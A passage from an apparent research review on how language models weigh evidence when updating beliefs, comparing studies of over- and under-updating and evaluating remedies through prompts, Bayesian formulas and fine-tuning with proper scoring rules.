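Noise lowers the slopes in both Imran's and Igoe's studies, but a low slope means under-updating in Imran's and over-updating in Igoe's. A model that updates perfectly could therefore appear to move too little in Imran's study and too much in Igoe's.

Noise probably exaggerates both results. But most of Imran's models still under-update after a generous allowance for noise, and one of Igoe's models over-updated even without random sampling. The games and the forecasting experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because the testers knew the correct values exactly. In the games, random error in the measured beliefs could explain why the correlation fell, but not why the slope did.

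*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) adds that a slope depends on the beliefs a model starts with as well as on its skill at updating. A model that starts at 90% can rise by no more than 10 points, however strong the evidence. Education researchers usually correct for the same problem in test scores by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible. A rise from 90% to 95% is then half of the possible gain, and a rise from 50% to 55% is a tenth.

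### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues showed in an experiment with cards that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If models do the same, studies with weak evidence would find over-updating and studies with strong evidence would find under-updating, which might explain most of the conflict between them.

Many of the results fit this pattern. Igoe and colleagues showed their models mostly inconclusive findings, and the models over-updated. The models that Akke and colleagues tested overreacted to a handful of noisy results from a huge range of possible experiments, which is weak evidence. The small models that Bini and colleagues tested overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for predicting the next one. In the demand forecasts, the error changes direction between the stable and the unstable market, as expected.

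In the games, an opponent's move was equally informative in every round, but the models responded to it less in later rounds. The strength of the signal can't explain this decline because it stayed the same, but a failure to add up evidence can.

The other is the latitude experiment, which came closest to testing the human pattern directly because it varied the adviser's stated accuracy. Judging by when Gemma switched answers, it treated opposing advice from a 60% accurate source as about six times as strong as it was, in log-odds, and advice from a 70% accurate source as nearly four times as strong. The exaggeration falls as the signal gets stronger, as it does in people. But people already underreact slightly at 70%, where Gemma still overreacted strongly.

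The results that do fit the pattern seen in people also have a simpler possible explanation. A model that always moved by the same amount, however strong the evidence, would show this pattern perfectly, so the pattern is poor evidence that models share the rough sense of evidence strength that Augenblick and colleagues propose for people.

It is only a reasonable conjecture that language models share the human pattern. Akke and colleagues write that models have reproduced it in card tasks, citing Bini and colleagues, but the experiments in the cited work use textbook puzzles, forecasts of a random series and investment choices, not cards of varying accuracy. A small experiment could test the conjecture directly by giving current models a single card with an accuracy between 51% and 99%, asking each question at least twice, and running the whole set with and without reasoning.

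The current evidence suggests that the conflict is partly real. Some models overreact to evidence that is worthless or nearly so, and some respond less and less as evidence accumulates. These are different faults, and one model could have both. The broader claims that models in general over-update or under-update go beyond what any of these experiments shows.

### How to read a claim that models over-update

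1. Find out what the researchers counted as the correct update. Known likelihoods can support a claim about a single update, and outcomes can support one about the average over many. A human crowd or the model's own likelihoods can show only that the model moved further than the crowd did, or further than its own estimates implied.
2. If the result is a slope, check which variable predicts which. A slope below 1 means over-updating when the model's updates predict outcomes, and under-updating when the correct updates predict the model's.
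3. Look for a control in which the model answers the same question twice with no new evidence. If its answers differ by 10 points on average, an average movement of 12 points after real evidence means little.
4. Look for separate results for weak and strong evidence. A single average describes only the mixture of evidence in that study, and a different mixture could reverse it.
5. Check where the beliefs started and whether the answer scale could record the correct change. A model at 95% has little room to rise, and a ten-step scale can't show a change of three points.
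6. Check which models the researchers tested and whether those models could reason or run code before answering. A result from a small base model that answers at once is weak evidence about a current system that can work out the posterior.

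## Correcting how models weigh evidence

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt, which anyone can do. Asking a model for several separate judgements and combining them with a formula takes more work. Retraining takes the most, because it requires access to the model's parameters and thousands of examples with known answers.

### Instructions in the prompt

After giving a model a news outlet's claim, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four alternatives to just asking for its current answer. In one prompt they told the model to think step by step, and in another, described earlier, they had it rate the outlet's reliability first. In a "Bayesian" prompt, they told it to treat its previous answer as its prior and the outlet's reliability as the strength of the evidence. In a "defence" prompt, they asked whether its first answer had been correct and told it to keep that answer if so.

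Telling models to rate the source first roughly tripled the correlation between their updates and the outlet's real reliability, from 0.03 to 0.089, which is still tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions for systems that search the web. They take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason not to use them, but they won't make a model discount a fringe website as much as it should.

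The Bayesian prompt also improved how models used reliability, but it made them update too far and abandon correct answers more often. This may be partly because the prompt mentioned a prior and instructed the model to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources, but didn't ask how sure the model was of its first answer, which Bayes' rule also requires. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a source with 90% accuracy contradicts them. Bayes' rule lowers their confidence to 68%, so they should still give the same answer.

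The defence prompt made models keep more of their correct answers. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on that measure, so the gain is only useful if the model still accepts corrections when it is wrong. Thinking step by step improved two of the measures related to the truth of the claims. Each prompt mostly improved what it drew attention to, and none fixed every problem.

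Telling a model to use Bayes' rule does not make it follow the rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, models read evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three instalments. The evidence that most favoured conviction came first in one version and last in the other. By the third instalment a model had read the same evidence either way, so the order should not have mattered. All six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, departed from this standard, and the departures persisted when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule. The prompts described the testimony but did not include any measure of its strength, so the models still had to judge the likelihoods themselves, which is harder than applying the formula.

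General advice to be rational may do even less. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to forecast series like those in Bini and colleagues' tests, where each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus noise. They compared each revision of a forecast with the error that followed. When a forecaster raises a forecast too far, the actual value tends to be lower than the forecast, so overreaction produces a negative coefficient.

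| Added to the prompt | Coefficient, ρ = 0 | Coefficient, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| A definition of extrapolation bias and a warning to avoid it | −0.438 | −0.150 |

Calling the model rational made no real difference. The warning removed 42% of the measured bias when ρ was 1, where the latest value is the best available forecast, but only 4% when ρ was 0, where the latest value is useless and correction was needed more. When the same model forecast monthly share returns, the warning reduced the influence of the latest month from 0.39 to 0.23, but calling the model rational raised it to 0.43.

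The most helpful instructions seem to add a step the model would otherwise skip, as when models wrote out the counts of heads and tails before answering.

### Leaving the calculation to a formula

Another approach is to let the model judge the evidence and have a program do the arithmetic. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. The system measures surprise by how much a result changes a model's belief, so it needs a way to combine the result with the model's prior belief.

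In a February 2026 update, the researchers report a small test of whether a model can do this unaided. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. After the researchers showed it 25 statements supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it, the probability fell to 0.51, as if it had started at 0.5. An explicit calculation gave 0.74.

The calculation pools votes. The program repeatedly asks the model whether the hypothesis is true, n times before the evidence and n times after it. If k₁ of the early votes and k₂ of the later votes are "true", then

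belief before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

For example, if 30 of 30 votes are "true" before the evidence and 15 of 30 are "true" after it, the result falls from 31/32, or 0.97, to 46/62, or 0.74.

This prevents new evidence from erasing the prior, but the formula contains no likelihood ratio. If the statements on the two sides were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the belief at 0.96. The formula instead roughly averages the old belief and the new votes, so it removes only about half of the error. It can even lower the belief after supporting evidence. If all 30 early votes are "true", and the model then reads supporting evidence but its new votes don't reflect the prior and only 24 of 30 are "true", the calculated belief falls from 0.97 to 0.89.

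The updated system's answer also depends on how much the user chooses to count the later votes. In the example above, counting them double gives 0.66 and counting them half gives 0.82. The test therefore shows that a formula can protect a prior, but it doesn't show that 0.74 was the right answer. It also covers only one hypothesis and one old model.

A better version would follow Bayes' rule directly. The model gives a prior, then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The program takes the ratio of those two probabilities for each piece and multiplies the ratios. In the early experiments on people, a machine that combined their separate judgements this way came closer to Bayes' rule than the people did. This method also leaves a record, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which piece of evidence had the most influence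 and dispute the number assigned to it.

The program doesn't check the likelihood ratios the model gives it. Suppose five independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they should raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.88. If a confident tone leads the model to judge each ratio as 2, the program returns 0.97. The error grows with each report because the program multiplies the ratios. With only one report, it would return 0.67 instead of 0.60.

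Treating dependent evidence as independent can cause larger errors. An agency report with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.67, and ten newspapers that copy it should add nothing. A program that treats all ten as independent multiplies the odds by 1,024 and returns 0.999. Its precision makes this result look more trustworthy than a rough guess.

The program can avoid this by using the probability of each item given the items already counted, which makes the ratio for a pure copy 1. But the model still has to detect that the reports share a source. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study did badly at this even when the repeated tables were identical.

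A formula can also correct a model's final probabilities, but this requires known outcomes for similar questions. Igoe and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of untrained models, and the results matched the observed frequencies almost as well as the probabilities of the models they had trained did.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

Training can reward a model for probabilities that match what happens, but only if the reward has the right shape. Suppose a model's best estimate is that a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If it states a probability p, its expected Brier score is

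0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

This average penalty is lowest when p is 0.7. The honest answer of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.30 for an answer of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if an honest probability always gives the best expected score.

An alternative penalty, the distance between p and the outcome, fails this test. The honest answer of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, but an answer of 1 would receive only 0.30. Training on that penalty would teach the model to exaggerate.

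Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with proper scoring rules on 32,000 biological hypotheses from each of their three collections, and they call the resulting models Ibis0. They trained two versions with a reward based on the Brier score, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. They trained the third, a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text, with a logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule.

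All three versions beat a constant answer of 50% in every collection. The classifier made the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for the constant answer. It ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one 82% of the time. But the slope of outcomes on its updates was 0.41, where 1 is ideal, so its log-odds moved about 2.4 times as far as the outcomes justified. The version that answered immediately came closest to the ideal, with a slope of 0.89, and was the only one whose margin of error included 1.

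A proper scoring rule does not prevent this mismatch because it scores only the final probability. A model can forecast well because of its background knowledge of genes, or because a starting probability that is too low offsets an update that is too large. Getting updates of the right size requires measuring them separately from forecast accuracy.

Training also made the updates more consistent. Before training, Qwen3's joint update on two opposing findings differed from the sum of its separate updates by about 7.5 decibans. This gap shrank to less than 1 deciban in the two versions trained on the Brier score, but was still 4.2 decibans in the classifier. Reasoning no longer helped after training, since the version that reasoned first made slightly worse forecasts than the one that answered immediately.

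These gains carried over only partly to new subjects. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two collections and tested it on the third. By Brier score, the classifier kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the drug questions but only 26% on the genetic ones. Its probabilities were still on about the right scale, but it could no longer rank the hypotheses well, presumably because ranking takes knowledge of the field.

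Exactly half of the hypotheses in each collection were true, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain even the transfer of scale. A model that had learned to expect half of all hypotheses to be true would seem well calibrated on any test built this way, but it would do badly in a field where only one in ten is true.

A trained model may still need a formula to use its better probabilities. When Igoe and colleagues asked models to choose which experiment to look at next, Ibis0 did no better than untrained models. It did much better when a program used its probabilities to calculate which result would reduce uncertainty most. The program's first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that chose directly. The classifier supplied the measure of uncertainty, which may favour a method built on Ibis0. The program was only slightly better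 than Claude Opus 5 at raising belief in the correct conclusion.

### Training on the correct answer

Outcomes are a noisy training signal. After three heads in three tosses of the coin used earlier, the probability that it favours heads is 0.77. When a model is trained on outcomes, each example records only whether the coin favoured heads, so the model needs many such examples to learn the right number. If the trainer can calculate this posterior probability, every example can include it.

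Training a model on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian program seems to work better than training it on the true answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares these two kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, on a task in which a model recommends flights after a few observations. Training on the Bayesian outputs brought the model close to Bayesian behaviour, and closer than training on the true answers did. The Bayesian-trained model also had quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and used them to some extent in its recommendations. When the researchers swapped the two models' internal beliefs, part of the advantage moved with them, so the training had changed more than the style of the answers.

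Gao and colleagues used the same idea to reduce overreaction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 forecasting problems, with the best possible forecast as the target for each. They froze the original parameters and trained a small added set, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars. After training, the coefficient on new series was between −0.073 and −0.003, compared with −0.456 to −0.260 before, and none of the new values was distinguishable from zero.

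That coefficient can be misleading because a revision is the difference between the latest forecast and the forecast made one round earlier for the same value. When ρ is 0, both forecasts should always be zero. If the earlier forecast were always zero, even tiny errors in the latest one would produce a coefficient of −1. Scatter in the earlier forecasts would pull the coefficient towards zero.

The spread of the forecasts is easier to interpret. This table compares the standard deviation of the model's forecasts for the next value with that of ideal forecasts, calculated from ρ and the size of the noise.

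| ρ | Ideal forecasts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before training, the model's forecasts varied almost as much when the latest value was useless as when it was fairly informative. Afterwards, they varied little when ρ was low and by about the right amount when it was high, so training had not simply made all the forecasts less variable. Forecasts two steps ahead improved less. When ρ was 0, they became less scattered, but their average, which should have been zero, rose from 3 to 6.

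Nobody knows the best possible forecast for share prices, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual monthly returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before training, each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points. The negative sign fits the tendency of monthly returns to reverse slightly, but it doesn't show that the size of the effect is right. Each task had its own training data and was tested on new examples of the same task, so the results don't show whether a model that has stopped overreacting to a series of numbers would also react less to a dramatic news story.

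Evidence in ordinary language is harder to train on because the trainer first has to work out the posterior. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports an attempt at such training using the Old Bailey trials. The researchers trained three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to match posteriors calculated with stated formulas. These included Bayes' rule and several deliberately biased rules, chosen to simulate different kinds of people. After training, the average error fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23 on versions of these rules more extreme than those used in training.

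An error of 0.17 is still large. For example, a model could answer 0.60 when the formula gives 0.77. In a separate test, the researchers trained models only on Grether's rule and tested them on other rules. The training carried over best to Bayes' rule, which is a special case of Grether's, and worst to the rule that resembled Grether's least.

The method also has the same weakness as an external formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the strength of the evidence, so a model trained this way can learn Gemini's misjudgements. The training used only trials whose evidence was roughly independent, because the formula could give an exact posterior only for those, so the model gets no practice with witnesses who have repeated each other's stories.

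### Checks for a corrected model

A remedy can reduce a model's average error by making it respond less to all evidence. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13 on biological findings, so multiplying its log-odds updates by 0.13 would correct them on average. But most of those findings were inconclusive. If the same model read a good trial with a likelihood ratio of 20 and correctly moved from 0.50 to 0.95, the correction would reduce its answer to 0.60.

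The most important check is therefore whether a corrected model still changes its judgment when given strong evidence. The other checks test for specific side effects of the corrections.

| Check | Correct response | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 heads in 25 tosses of the 60–40 coin, from a prior of 0.50 | Rises to 0.998 | The model has become cautious about everything |
| A source that is right half the time contradicts a yes-or-no answer | No change | The model still reacts to mere contradiction |
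| A source with 90% accuracy contradicts a yes-or-no answer held at 60% | Changes its answer | The model has learned to defend its first answer |
| Equally strong evidence on both sides, after a prior of 0.96 | Stays at 0.96 | The remedy averages evidence instead of adding it up |
| Ten copies of one report | Same belief as after one copy | The formula counts dependent evidence repeatedly |
| The same facts in plain and vivid wording | No change, if the wording carries no information | Tone still affects the estimated likelihoods |
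| Claims from a new field, with a prompt stating that one in ten is true | Probabilities average about 10% | The model has learned the base rate of its training set |

Testers should give the original model the same tests, and ask every question at least twice, to separate the effect of the remedy from noise. They should also check forecasting accuracy, since a model could pass every test and still know too little about a field to judge its evidence. Igoe and colleagues checked the size, order and consistency of updates as well as accuracy, but they tested only the classifier on a new field. It is still unknown whether the version with the best-sized updates would also size them well on an unfamiliar subject.
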